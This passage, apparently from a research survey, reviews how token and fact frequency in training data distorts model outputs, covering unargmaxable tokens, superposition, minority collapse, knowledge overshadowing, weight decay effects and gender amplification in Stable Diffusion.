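| MoS | 200 | 2,009 | 40.0% | 97.3% | 30.9% |

The trigram column is good evidence that the small models gave these words too little probability, since simple counts did far better. Mixing some trigram probability into the 100-dimensional MoS model, only in contexts that had preceded an interior word in training, cut its perplexity on interior words in new text from 646 to 307. A perplexity of 307 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 307 equally likely words. Overall perplexity hardly changed, from 67.4 to 67.0, because interior words are rare.

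Whether the hull was the cause is less clear. The theorem caps every interior word below 50%, so an average of 40% would require most of the 500 words to be close to that cap. More likely, the approximate test wrongly classed some words as interior. Vector length also matters. Among words in the 100-dimensional MoS model with vectors as short as those of the interior words, the highest probability averaged 1.4% for interior words and 4.1% for the rest. This difference is much smaller than the one in the table.

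### The search for unreachable tokens in larger models

Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez (2022), in *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice*, looked for the same problem in models people were using. They call a token unargmaxable if no hidden state can make it the most probable one. Their method is exact and accounts for biases, which matter because a high bias can make an interior word the most probable when the hidden state is short.

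For each token, they first ran a quick search for a hidden state that gives that token the highest probability. The search started from the token's own vector. If another token had a higher probability, the search reflected the hidden state across the boundary where the two tokens tie and tried again, up to 2,500 times. If the search failed, they used linear programming, which either finds a suitable hidden state with every value between −100 and 100 or proves that none exists.

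| Models | Checked | With unargmaxable tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLM-RoBERTa, GPT-2) | 7 | 0 |
| Helsinki translation models | 32 | 13 |
| Edinburgh translation models | 82 | 0 |
| Bergamot translation models | 25 | 0 |
| FAIR translation models | 4 | 0 |

The 13 affected models each had between 1 and 184 unargmaxable tokens, or 584 in total, counting a token once for each model it affects. Nearly all were single characters or garbled fragments. Only two were recognisable word stems, "erecti" and most of the Russian word for "preliminary", and both were rare by-products of splitting words into tokens. Grivas and colleagues conclude that the effect on translations is negligible.

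These results differ from the earlier ones mostly because of the number of dimensions. The translation models had at least 256, and Grivas and colleagues estimate that 10,000 random vectors would leave no token unargmaxable beyond about 30 dimensions. This estimate also supports the suspicion that many of the "interior" words in the 200-dimensional models were not interior. Training can evidently produce worse arrangements than chance, though, and rare tokens were generally the hardest to make the top prediction. Random starting values also matter. In three Chinese-to-English models that differed only in those values, the quick search failed for 8, 3 and 366 tokens.

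Later work supports the negative result for language models. In *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023) checked two transformer language models and found no output vector inside the hull of the others. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes how to find unargmaxable tokens from a model's outputs alone, so outsiders could check some commercial models too.

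A token that can come first can still have the wrong probability, so these searches rule out only the most extreme distortion.

### Whether a few hundred dimensions are enough

Godey and Artzi (2026), in *Lost in Backpropagation*, prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability in every context, however large the vocabulary. If all the output vectors lie on a circle, a hidden state that points at one of them ranks that token first, and lengthening the hidden state raises the token's probability from an equal share among all tokens towards 100%. This shows what is possible but is not a practical design, because with GPT-2's 50,257 tokens on a circle of radius 1, a probability of 98.7% would require a hidden state with a length of about 640 million.

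Getting several probabilities right at once is harder. Word vectors roughly satisfy king − man + woman = queen, a pattern Arora and colleagues wanted to explain. If output vectors satisfied it exactly and there were no biases, the logits of "king" and "woman" would always add up to those of "queen" and "man". After the softmax, p(king) × p(woman) would therefore equal p(queen) × p(man) in every context. If "king" and "woman" should each follow a prompt half the time, the model would minimize its loss by giving all four words 25%, so half the probability would go to words that never occur there. Godey and Artzi cite a 2022 paper by Chang and McCallum on this kind of limit, which arises when the likely next words have little in common.

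In real models, the equation holds only roughly, and with hundreds of dimensions a model can depart from it. *SoftMax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) proves that even an output layer filled with random numbers can give accurate probabilities to a fairly large number of the most likely tokens at once. But *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* (2026) concludes that the number of dimensions needed grows in proportion to the number of plausible next tokens. If so, a shortage of dimensions would do the most harm on open-ended prompts, such as one asking for a character's name.

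Izzo (2026), in *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions*, tested whether a shortage of dimensions explains why the Pythia language models depart from their training data. For about 84,000 strings in the data, Izzo counted which tokens came next. He then fitted one free vector to each string and one to each token, without the transformer. Each vector had 2,560 numbers, as in the Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. The resulting probabilities matched the counts far more closely than those of any Pythia model, including larger ones, so the number of dimensions doesn't explain the mismatch on these strings. Izzo leaves open whether the fit would hold with many more strings. The real models made about 300 billion predictions in training with a single set of output vectors.

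The output layer may do more harm during training. At each position, the loss implies a correction for every token's logit, but the rest of the network receives only one number per dimension. Godey and Artzi found that 95–99% of the correction's length disappears at this step in GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3.

They also trained a transformer with 576 dimensions on an artificial language in which every text repeats a single symbol. The model continued a sample text correctly when the language had 16,384 symbols, but with 131,072 it failed at every learning rate they tried. They kept the amount of training text the same, so the average symbol appeared about 2,500 times in the smaller language and about 300 times in the larger one. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of compression from that of rarity.

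### Superposition: more concepts than dimensions

GPT-2's 768 dimensions have room for only 768 directions at right angles to one another, and a language model plausibly needs to represent many more concepts than that. The superposition hypothesis is that networks fit them in by letting their directions overlap. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives two conditions for this to work: only a few concepts are present at a time, and the model can tolerate small errors.

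*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) gives an example in which the directions for red, green and blue lie in two dimensions, each with length 1 and 120° apart. When only red is present, the dot products are 1 for red and −0.5 for the other two, and a cutoff at zero removes the negative values. When red and blue are both present, the dot product for each is 0.5 instead of 1. If each colour independently appears in half of all texts, 75% of the texts that contain red also contain another colour. If each appears in 1% of texts, only 2% do. Concepts that share a space therefore interfere with each other much less often when they are rare.

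*Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026) describes how Anthropic researchers tested the idea by training toy networks on data with known features and varying how rare the features were. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) reports a replication. When there were as many dimensions as features, each feature had its own dimension, however rare the features were. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each absent 99% of the time, every feature overlapped slightly with many others. A standard score for how much of a dimension each feature has to itself fell below the level that suggests a feature is missing, even though the features' vectors were longer than those of features with their own dimension (a squared length of 1.40 against 1).

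All the features in each run were equally rare, so these experiments don't show what happens when a rare concept competes with common ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* suggests that frequent concepts may need cleaner directions, which would leave rare concepts to share directions.

Even if that is right, a model won't necessarily write about rare concepts too seldom. Overlap makes a word too likely in some contexts, and training can lower the word's bias to compensate. Suppose a rare word is equally frequent in all texts, but its vector overlaps with that of a concept found in 10% of them. If the overlap raises the word's logit by 0.5 in those texts, it multiplies the word's probability there by about 1.65. Once training has lowered the bias enough for the word's average probability to match its frequency in the corpus, the word is 55% too common in those texts and 6% too rare everywhere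 else.

### Minority collapse

Strong imbalance can also make the vectors of rare classes merge. Fang, He and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Deep Neural Networks via Layer-Peeled Model*, study a simplified classifier with an output vector for each class and a hidden state for each training example. Training can set these vectors and hidden states to any values that keep their average squared length within a limit, which stands in for weight decay.

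When all classes are equally common, the best solution spreads the output vectors as far apart as possible, at equal angles. If some classes have R times as many examples as the others, the vectors of the rare classes move closer together as R grows. Beyond a certain R they are identical, and the classifier gives all rare classes the same probability for every input. Fang and colleagues call this minority collapse. It happens because the total length of the vectors is limited and common classes account for most of the loss, so the best solution uses that length to tell the common classes apart.

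They proved that the vectors merge as R goes to infinity, and found the finite threshold by computation. *Neural Collapse for Unconstrained Feature Model under Cross-entropy Loss with Imbalanced Data* (2023) and *Neural Collapse for Cross-entropy Class-Imbalanced Learning with Unconstrained ReLU Feature Model* (2024) later derived it exactly under slightly different assumptions. The threshold depends on regularisation strength as well as on R. If regularisation is strong enough, even the common classes collapse.

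Fang and colleagues also saw the merger in real image classifiers with ten classes. In one test, they held each rare class at five or six examples and added more examples of the common classes. When the common classes had 1,000 times as many examples as the rare ones, accuracy on new images of the rare classes got worse.

Crowding could make some rare words too common in the output and others too rare. If two tokens with frequencies of 3 and 1 per million had identical vectors and no biases, each would appear 2 times per million, assuming training still got their total right, so the rarer one would appear twice as often as it should. Separate biases would correct both averages, but the ratio between the two probabilities would still be the same in every text, regardless of which token fit better.

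It is doubtful whether this happens in language models. *Imbalance Trouble* (2022) shows that minority collapse does not occur at any finite R without regularisation, and that with a small weight decay, about 0.0005, it occurs only when R is above 1,000. Language exceeds that ratio, since "the" is about 50,000 times as common as a word that occurs once in a million words. But the threshold comes from image classifiers with few classes and one right answer for each input, whereas most contexts in language allow several next words.

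*Linguistic Collapse* (2024) examines hundreds of language models and finds that, as their size and training increase, they move towards the evenly spread pattern of balanced classifiers, even though token frequencies are very unequal.

Merging can also occur in hidden states. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar hidden states to examples of the same class, without predicting the class. *Optimal Representations for Generalized Contrastive Learning with Imbalanced Datasets* (2026) proves that under one common version of this method, the representations of equally rare classes merge whenever a single class makes up at least 92.92% of the data. No single token makes up close to that share of a text, but the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, so merging could start at a lower share.

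The theory in *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) suggests that the vectors for rare classes separate from each other late in training rather than staying merged permanently. The paper analyses a case in which half the classes are R times as common as the rest. The strongest directions in the vectors separate common classes from each other, the next one separates common from rare, and the weakest separate rare classes from each other. Training picks up the strong distinctions first.

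An image classifier trained on handwritten digits with unequal frequencies learned the common digits before the rare ones. By step 13 it recognised only the common digits, at step 55 its only errors were confusing rare digits with each other, and by step 60 it made no mistakes. If training had stopped at step 55, the rare classes would have looked partly merged, even though the network was able to separate them.

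## Training experiments that vary frequency or regularisation

Researchers can test how frequency affects a model by training models that differ only in how often something occurs in the data, or only in one training setting. Any consistent difference in the outputs must come from that change. It is harder to establish how the change produces the difference, because training adjusts every weight. For example, repeating a fact more often changes the output vectors, the attention and the hidden states at every layer, any of which could alter the answer.

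### Popular facts that displace rare ones

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial facts that are easy to confuse. They illustrate this with "Happy New", which continues with "Year", and "Happy Groundhog", which continues with "Day". Only the second word distinguishes the prompts. The training sentences were strings of random tokens, so their meaning could not affect the results. For each rare fact there were 2, 5, 10, 25, 50 or 100 popular facts that shared part of its prompt but all had one other answer.

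The rare prompt always had the rare answer in the training text, so the reference frequency of the popular answer after that prompt is zero. Zhang and colleagues speak of knowledge overshadowing when a model gives the popular answer anyway. They measure it with a relative error rate:

R = (share of rare prompts that get the popular answer) / (share of popular prompts that get the popular answer).

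If a model gives the popular answer to 90% of popular prompts and 45% of rare ones, R is 50%. If R is 100%, the distinguishing part of the prompt doesn't affect how often the model gives the popular answer.

They found that R rises with the logarithm of the popularity ratio P:

R = α log(P/P₀).

Here α is the slope, and P₀ is the ratio at which the fitted line reaches zero. The paper shows the fits as graphs and doesn't give values for α or P₀. The form of the law implies that going from 2:1 to 10:1 adds as much error as going from 10:1 to 50:1. The law can't hold for all ratios, because the share of rare prompts that get the popular answer can't exceed 100%.

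A rise of this shape doesn't require the rare fact's vectors to get worse as the ratio increases. Suppose the shared part of the prompt gives the popular answer log odds of log P, which is what the data imply for that part alone. Suppose also that the distinguishing token lowers these log odds by 3, whatever the ratio. The popular answer then has these probabilities after the rare prompt:

| Popularity ratio | Probability of the popular answer |
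|---|---|
| 2:1 | 9% |
| 5:1 | 20% |
| 10:1 | 33% |
| 25:1 | 55% |
| 50:1 | 71% |
| 100:1 | 83% |

The probability of the popular answer rises roughly linearly with the logarithm of the ratio from 5:1 to 50:1, although the distinguishing token has the same effect at every ratio. The training text completely rules out the popular answer, so this effect is too weak.

Zhang and colleagues offer a different explanation, in which the representations of the distinguishing tokens merge into the representation of the shared text, but they leave the study of internal representations to later work. They derive an upper bound on the model's error for popular facts, and this bound falls as those facts become more numerous. It doesn't cover the rare facts, so it can't explain the errors on them without further assumptions.

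The error rate also rose with the logarithm of relative length, which is the length of the prompt divided by the length of its distinguishing part. Length can have a similar effect in a finished model, without changing any learned vector. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4o how likely a cat was to be alive if it was already dead when put into Schrödinger's box, and it answered 0%. When the dead cat was one item in a longer description of the box, it answered 50%, the correct answer to the usual version of the puzzle. This is a single example, but it fits the finding on length.

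Among models ranging from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, the larger ones made more of these errors. The paper's main text describes all the models as trained from scratch, but its appendix mentions fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on the artificial data. If the larger models started from existing weights, they differed from the smaller ones in more than size.

Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned existing models on invented facts in ordinary language. In one group of facts, five events took place in Dubai and a sixth in Istanbul. Other tasks involved dates, gender, negation, arithmetic, logic and altered proverbs. The lines fitted to the artificial data predicted the new error rates with an average relative error of 8.0%. For an actual rate of 50%, that would mean a prediction of about 46% or 54%. This is good evidence that the pattern isn't limited to random tokens, though the fine-tuning data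 had the same artificial structure of one exception among many similar facts.

There is less evidence from ordinary training data. Zhang and colleagues give five examples from OLMo-7B, whose training corpus is public. When they asked the model for outstanding female AI scientists, its answers included Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio, who are men. They counted 431 mentions of male AI scientists in the corpus and none of female ones, so the cause may be missing data rather than displaced knowledge.

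Other work suggests that the popularity of an answer matters less than how often it occurs with the subject of the question. *Popular but Wrong* (2025) compares three measures of popularity and finds that accuracy correlates most strongly with this co-occurrence. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) uses questions about pairs of scientists to test whether models prefer famous names. The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a preference for famous names would have led to more. The paper measures fame by page length, page views and external links, so its result is only indirect evidence about training frequency.

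Zhang and colleagues also found a way to recover some of the rare answers. Their method, CoDA, deletes tokens from the prompt one at a time to look for an overshadowed token. It then scores each likely answer by its log probability after the full prompt minus its log probability after the prompt without that token. This cancels any preference for the popular answer that doesn't depend on the deleted token. On the artificial facts, accuracy rose from 20.8% to 46.8% for Llama 2 7B and from 21.6% to 49.5% for Mistral 7B, so the distinguishing token must have affected the logits in many cases where the model's first choice was wrong. CoDA works much like logit adjustment, except that the amount subtracted depends on the prompt, and it doesn't change any vectors.

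### How the errors come and go during training

These errors can disappear with enough training. In *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) trained Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters on similar groups of random tokens, with popular-to-rare ratios of 5, 25 and 100 to 1. Each prompt had four shared tokens and one distinguishing token. After every pass through the data, they tested 500 popular and 500 rare prompts. The relative error rate often climbed to nearly 100% early in training and later fell to zero.

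The fall to zero is expected when minimising cross-entropy loss. Huang and colleagues attribute the earlier rise to how the loss is divided between the facts. If all facts have about the same loss at first, the rare ones account for a sixth of the total at 5:1 and about 1% at 100:1, so each update mostly improves the model's predictions of the popular facts. Once the model has learned those, the rare facts make up much of the remaining loss, and the error rate starts to fall. In models of different sizes, they found that the rare facts' share of the loss and the error rate changed together in this way.

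Larger models started and stopped making the errors earlier, so which model errs more can depend on when training stops. This qualifies Zhang and colleagues' finding that larger models err more.

Models also recovered faster at higher popularity ratios. This seems to contradict the logarithmic law, but Huang and colleagues kept the total number of tokens fixed, so a higher ratio left room for fewer rare facts. With 2.6 million tokens and six tokens per fact, a dataset holds about 72,000 rare facts at 5:1 and only about 4,300 at 100:1. The models therefore had fewer exceptions to memorise, which Huang and colleagues give as a reason for the faster recovery. Models trained on larger datasets, which contained more exceptions, recovered more slowly.

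Huang and colleagues trained models on datasets of at most 26 million tokens. Large language models usually train on far more text and repeat it far less often, so Huang and colleagues suggest that many rare facts remain under-trained when training ends. This is plausible, but their experiments did not test it at that scale.

### Attention to the distinguishing token

Huang and colleagues also looked for the source of the errors inside the models. They estimated how much each connection between components contributed to the rare answer's lead over the popular one, and removed those that contributed little, leaving a smaller network called a circuit. They then examined the circuit's attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones.

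Some attention heads gave the distinguishing token more than 20% of their attention, the share it would get if attention were spread evenly over the prompt's five tokens. These heads appeared in the circuit as the error rate fell, and some dropped out when it rose. In one circuit, the rare answer overtook the popular one at layer 5, where one of these heads fed into the layer's next component.

In a model fine-tuned on invented facts, running only the circuit could restore the right answer. These are three of the published cases, with the probabilities of the first token of each answer:

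| Subject of the prompt | Popular answer, full model | Rare answer, full model | Popular answer, circuit | Rare answer, circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psionic wave emitters | 37.2% | 17.7% | 3.8% | 46.3% |
| Ectoplasmic conduit | 49.3% | 2.4% | 28.0% | 47.2% |
| Shard Relic | 91.9% | 6.7% | 2.1% | 51.0% |

For each case, they searched for the number of connections that gave the rare answer the greatest lead, so some success was to be expected. They leave a systematic evaluation to later work.

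Huang and colleagues measured attention and loss, not the length or strength of any vector for the rare fact, so their findings don't identify a vector that is out of proportion. Low attention to the distinguishing token could leave its information weakly represented, in a broad sense, in the final hidden state. But the circuits used the same output vectors as the full model. In the cases above, the rare answer could rank first with those vectors unchanged, so they weren't what kept it from ranking first in the full model.

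### Weight decay and rare tokens

A training setting can also affect rare tokens when the data stay the same. In *The Fair Language Model Paradox*, Pinto, Galanti and Balestriero (2024) varied weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each update. They trained four models with 270 million to 3 billion parameters on 25,000 or 75,000 film reviews, with a vocabulary of 32,005 tokens. They calculated the loss in two ways. The usual average counts every position in the text equally, so common tokens dominate it. The other averages the loss for each vocabulary token first and then averages those results, so a token that occurs twice counts as much as "the".

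| Weight decay | Average loss | Loss averaged per token type | Accuracy per token type |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.051 | 0.066 | 98.80% |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.070 | 98.78% |
| 0.3 | 0.054 | 0.078 | 98.78% |
| 0.5 | 0.056 | 0.090 | 98.76% |
| 1.0 | 0.068 | 0.163 | 98.71% |

Raising weight decay from 0 to 1 increased the average loss by a third, while the loss per token type more than doubled. The increase was steepest for tokens that occurred only one to three times in the data. Developers who track only the average loss could easily miss this effect on rare tokens.

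The effect on a model's output would depend on the decoding method. A loss of 0.066 corresponds to a typical probability of 93.6% for the correct token, and a loss of 0.163 to 85.0%. Accuracy fell by less than 0.1 percentage points, so greedy decoding would choose almost the same tokens in these contexts, but sampling would miss the correct token more often at the higher loss.

The models might still produce rare tokens often enough overall, because the loss for a token covers only the places where it actually comes next. For example, if a token has a corpus frequency of one in a million and a model gives it a probability of 85% in the right places, an average probability of 0.15 in a million everywhere else would bring its overall frequency back up to one in a million. The token would then appear as often as it should, but sometimes in the wrong places. Pinto and colleagues' measurements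 can't distinguish this from underuse.

The datasets were also small, and the losses were measured on the training reviews. With 64 examples per step and 10,000 steps, the models went through the smaller dataset about 26 times, and losses this low mean they had largely memorised it. The experiment shows that weight decay makes rare tokens harder to memorise, but the effect may not be as strong in a model that sees most of its text once.

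The damage to rare tokens could well involve their vectors. With the usual form of the optimiser that Pinto and colleagues used, a weight that receives no other adjustment would lose about 22% of its size over the run at a weight decay of 1, and about 2% at 0.1. A rare token gets few updates that would build its vector back up. Pinto and colleagues support a link between decay and vectors with a theorem about a simplified model, in which a token must occur a minimum number of times to be learned at all in the best solution. If the penalties on output vectors and hidden states are equal, doubling both quadruples this minimum. In this model, as in the theory of minority collapse, the hidden states can take any values during training. The model also assumes at least as many dimensions as tokens, whereas real language models have far fewer dimensions than tokens. The experiments measured loss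 and learning speed, so they don't test whether shorter vectors caused the damage.

*Power-Law Decay Loss for Text Generation Finetuning* (Shao, 2025) proposes favouring rare tokens in training by dividing each token's loss by a power of its frequency, but reports no experiments. This weighting would create its own skew, because it changes which probabilities minimise the loss. Suppose a common word should follow a prompt 90% of the time and a rare word 10%, and the common word is 100 times as frequent in the corpus. If the method divides by the square root of frequency, the rare word's loss counts ten times as much. The loss is then lowest when the model gives the common word 47% and the rare word 53%, so even a model with ideal vectors would learn to overuse the rare word.

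*Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing* (Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues, 2024) presents a way to measure a model's frequency bias and a training method meant to reduce both that bias and the tendency of token vectors to cluster in a narrow cone. Because the method targets both, an improvement in both wouldn't establish that the clustering had caused the bias.

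### Larger vocabularies and vectors of equal length

Chung and Kim's experiment in *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) comes closest to isolating the vectors. They first trained models on the same text with vocabularies ranging from 24,000 to 196,000 tokens. At 24,000, nearly all of the 2,500 most common words already have their own token, so a larger vocabulary mostly adds rare tokens and makes the frequencies more unequal.

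The models had 85 million parameters, not counting the token vectors, and trained on about 7.5 billion tokens of educational web text. Going from the smallest vocabulary to the largest lowered the average loss on the 2,500 common words from 4.07 to 3.98. These words make up about three quarters of the text, and overall loss fell from 3.179 to 3.136 even though loss on rare words rose. The drop in overall loss was between 0.043 and 0.055 at all five learning rates tested.

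More unequal frequencies are only one possible cause of this shift. A larger vocabulary also divides the text into fewer tokens and adds parameters, because every new token needs vectors. When Chung and Kim shrank the rest of a model with a 49,000-token vocabulary to keep the total parameter count about the same, its loss was 3.563, much worse than the 3.179 of the model with a 24,000-token vocabulary. The larger vocabulary therefore helped only when the model was allowed to grow.

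A second experiment used the same data but held every token's input and output vectors at length one throughout training. Common tokens normally develop longer vectors in these models, which tends to raise their logits in the contexts where they fit. With equal lengths, both the loss on the 2,500 common words and the overall loss increased.

This is evidence that restricting the vectors can affect predictions even when the training text stays the same. The models also did worse without long vectors for common words, which suggests that such vectors are not a fault. However, not all models develop longer vectors for common words. GPT-2 and some of Menon and colleagues' image classifiers show the opposite pattern.

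The restriction also applied to the vectors for reading tokens, not just those for scoring them, and the rest of the network had to adapt to it from the first step. Part of the higher loss could come from training settings that suited the unrestricted model better. Doubling the learning rate lowered the unrestricted models' loss by 0.04 to 0.05, about as much as the larger vocabulary did. Chung and Kim also measured loss rather than output frequency, so their results don't show whether the model produced common words too rarely or predicted them in the wrong places.

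A cleaner test would change how often one concept occurs, measure its vector and the model's outputs, and then correct only the vector after training. Lampinen and colleagues did the first two steps, but with small networks that were not language models. The language-model experiments above are strong evidence that frequency and training settings can skew predictions, but none includes the last step, so they don't show how much of the skew is due to the vectors.

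## Comparisons of trained models with their training data

Training experiments mostly use small models or artificial facts. To study larger models and ordinary text, researchers can compare a trained model with counts from its training data. But they can't vary frequency independently, because common and rare things in a real corpus also differ in many other ways. They must also choose a reference frequency, and a poor choice can make a model look far more skewed than it is.

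### Co-occurrence and linear representations

*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, by Merullo, Smith and colleagues, examines about two dozen kinds of fact, such as a country's largest city or a musician's instrument. It uses three models whose training corpora are public. OLMo-7B and OLMo-1B were trained on Dolma, and GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, was trained on the Pile.

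The researchers built a linear map for each kind of fact. For the prompt "Miles Davis plays the", they measured how small changes to the middle-layer hidden state at the musician's name affect the final hidden state, from which the model predicts "trumpet". Averaging over eight examples gives a matrix and a fixed vector. If the model represents the relation linearly, these should turn any musician's hidden state into one that predicts the right instrument. They tested this by using the map to edit the hidden state for Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar". The causality score is the share of such edits that work.

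They then counted how often subject and object occur in the same stretch of training text, searching about 2 trillion tokens of Dolma. In the OLMo models, the causality score had a correlation of 0.82 with this count, compared with 0.66 for the frequency of the subject alone and 0.59 for the object alone. The average score passed 0.9 once pairs occurred together about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo-1B. Larger models may need fewer occurrences, but three models are too few to tell. For eight commonsense relations, such as the colour of a fruit, the correlation in OLMo-7B was only 0.42. Co-occurrence is a worse guide to how often a text states facts of this kind.

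Merullo and colleagues also tried the reverse, predicting frequency from the representation. They fitted a statistical model to OLMo-7B's scores to estimate how often an object such as "The Beatles" occurs in the corpus, and tested it on kinds of fact they had left out of the fitting. About 70% of the estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, and the typical error was a factor of about 8. When the estimates used only the language model's accuracy and the probability it gave the right answer, the typical error was a factor of about 67.

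The model fitted to OLMo, applied to GPT-J without adjustment to any counts from the Pile, put 65% of its estimates within a factor of ten of the true count, against 31% for always guessing the average. The advantage was small when a model fitted to GPT-J was applied to OLMo (49% against 41%). Individual estimates could also be far off. "Princess Diana" occurs 27,094 times in the Pile, but the estimate was 5,826 when based on the fact that she was Prince William's mother, and 131 when based on the same fact about Prince Harry.

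So the representation holds more information about frequency than the probability of the right answer does. This is expected if the outputs are sound, because a model should be nearly certain of the band's name after "John Lennon was the lead singer of", however rare that name is in the corpus. Frequency can therefore clearly affect the representation without skewing the answer. For example, a star and its constellation occur together only about 21 times on average, and edits worked in just 44% of cases, yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation 84% of the time when the prompt included five examples.

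It is unclear whether frequency causes the linear representation. Merullo and colleagues say that a causal claim would require training the models again with different co-occurrence counts, which they couldn't afford. The pattern isn't just a result of models improving as they train, because relations with enough co-occurrences already had high scores after 41 billion tokens, about 2% of the way through training. But facts about countries and large companies probably also appear in more varied sentences than facts about stars, and that variety, or the subjects' familiarity, might make a relation easier to represent linearly. The causality score also doesn't measure the length or strength of a vector, so it can't be used to judge whether a vector is out of proportion to training frequency.

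### Stable Diffusion and the choice of reference

In *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023) tested whether the image generator Stable Diffusion exaggerates the links between gender and occupation in its training data, a public collection of captioned images called LAION. For each of 62 occupations, they generated 500 images with each of four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". They compared these with 500 training images whose captions mention the occupation. They used an image classifier to label each person as male or female by appearance, and kept only images with a single face and a confident label.

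If G is the percentage of women in the generated images and T the percentage in the training images, then

amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|.

They left out occupations that skewed male in one set and female in the other. Over the rest, amplification averaged 12.57 points.

Women appeared in 25% of the training images of engineers but only 10% of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 percentage points. However, many training captions state the person's gender, and the prompts never do. Women made up 40% of the engineers in images whose captions included a gender word, but 10% in the rest. The prompts resemble the captions without gender words, so the generated images should be compared with that 10%, which gives zero amplification.

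This happens because people tend to mention gender when it is unusual for the job. In the training data, 68% of captions for female mechanics mention gender, against 30% for male ones. If women make up 20% of mechanics, dropping the captions that mention gender leaves 32% of the women and 70% of the men, or 6.4 women and 56 men out of every 100 mechanics. The share of women falls to about 10%, so the choice of captions alone halves the reference share.

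Captions and prompts differed in other ways too. Captions with the word "president" covered the heads of a local business association and of a basketball team's operations, while the prompts mostly produced heads of state. Seshadri and colleagues therefore also selected, for each occupation, the 500 captions closest in wording to the prompt. The table gives amplification in points for version 1.4 of Stable Diffusion:

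| Training captions used as the reference | Average of four prompts | "A photo of the face of" | "A portrait photo of" |
|---|---|---|---|
| All that mention the occupation | 12.57 | 10.24 | 17.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 | 6.49 | 13.58 |
| Those closest to the prompt | 6.76 | 3.59 | 12.62 |
| Closest to the prompt, without gender words | 4.35 | 1.11 | 8.72 |

The remaining 4.35 points could be real amplification or further mismatch. For two of the four prompts, the remainder was too small to distinguish from zero.

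They then removed the mismatch by using the training captions as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.68 points. That figure understates amplification, because most captions state the gender and the model followed them 98% of the time. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. It may be higher for new prompts, since the model had trained on these exact captions and may have partly memorized the images. Still, the true figure seems much closer to a few points than to twelve.

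A person who asks for a picture of an engineer still gets a woman only 10% of the time. The matched comparison changes the explanation, because a model can reproduce its training data for such prompts without an exaggerated vector. Some skew might also come from CLIP, a separate model that Stable Diffusion uses to process prompts and whose training data are not public. Seshadri and colleagues also used CLIP to label gender. No single figure is correct for an occupation, because the results vary with the wording of the prompt. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women.

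Comparisons of language models can have the same problem. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, counted 24 features of style in 1,000 outputs from each of 13 models, and divided each feature's rate by its rate in 100,000 documents from a training corpus. On average, headers were about 169 times as common in the outputs as in the documents, and semicolons only 3% as common. But the outputs answered prompts on set topics, while the documents were of every kind. Mahapatra calls this difference "context shift" and identifies it as the main source of the extreme ratios. Expository text has far more headers than a corpus full of fiction and forum posts, so even a model with perfect probabilities would have a high ratio for headers. Later training also affects some of these models, so the ratios reflect several causes.

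### Repeated passages

When a model generates text without a prompt, the whole training corpus is the natural reference for its output. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, made this comparison for passages repeated in the training data. They generated text from models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters and counted how often 100-character training passages reappeared. They scaled the counts to an amount of output equal to the training data, so a model that reproduced its data perfectly would generate a passage ten times if the data contained ten copies of it.

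On average, the models generated a passage with ten copies in the training data about 1,000 times as often as a passage with one. Both kinds of passage appeared far less often than they would have if the models had reproduced the training data perfectly, and the shortfall was larger for passages with fewer copies. The large ratio therefore reflects how rarely the models generated unique passages, rather than overproduction of repeated ones. In one model, only about one in a thousand 100-character stretches of output matched the training data at all.

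Small differences per token can produce such a ratio. A passage of 100 characters has roughly 25 tokens, and its probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each token is 10% more likely, the passage is about ten times as likely, and if each is 32% more likely, about 1,000 times.

Kandpal and colleagues expected a passage with twice as many copies to reappear twice as often, but this may be the wrong standard for a model that has to predict new text. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, describe a classic estimate, the Good–Turing formula, for how often an item should turn up in new data. For a passage that occurs m times in the corpus, the expected number of occurrences in a new corpus of the same size is

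(m + 1) × (number of passages that occur m + 1 times) / (number that occur m times).

Suppose that in an invented corpus a million passages occur once, 10,000 twice, 1,000 ten times and 800 eleven times. The Good-Turing formula gives a passage with one copy an expected count of 2 × 0.01 = 0.02, and a passage with ten copies 11 × 0.8 = 8.8. The ratio is 440, although the counts differ only by a factor of ten. The formula assumes independent observations, and copies of the same web page aren't independent. But most long passages in a corpus are unique and won't recur, so a good predictor should give them very little probability. At least some of the disproportion that Kandpal and colleagues found could therefore be sound prediction.

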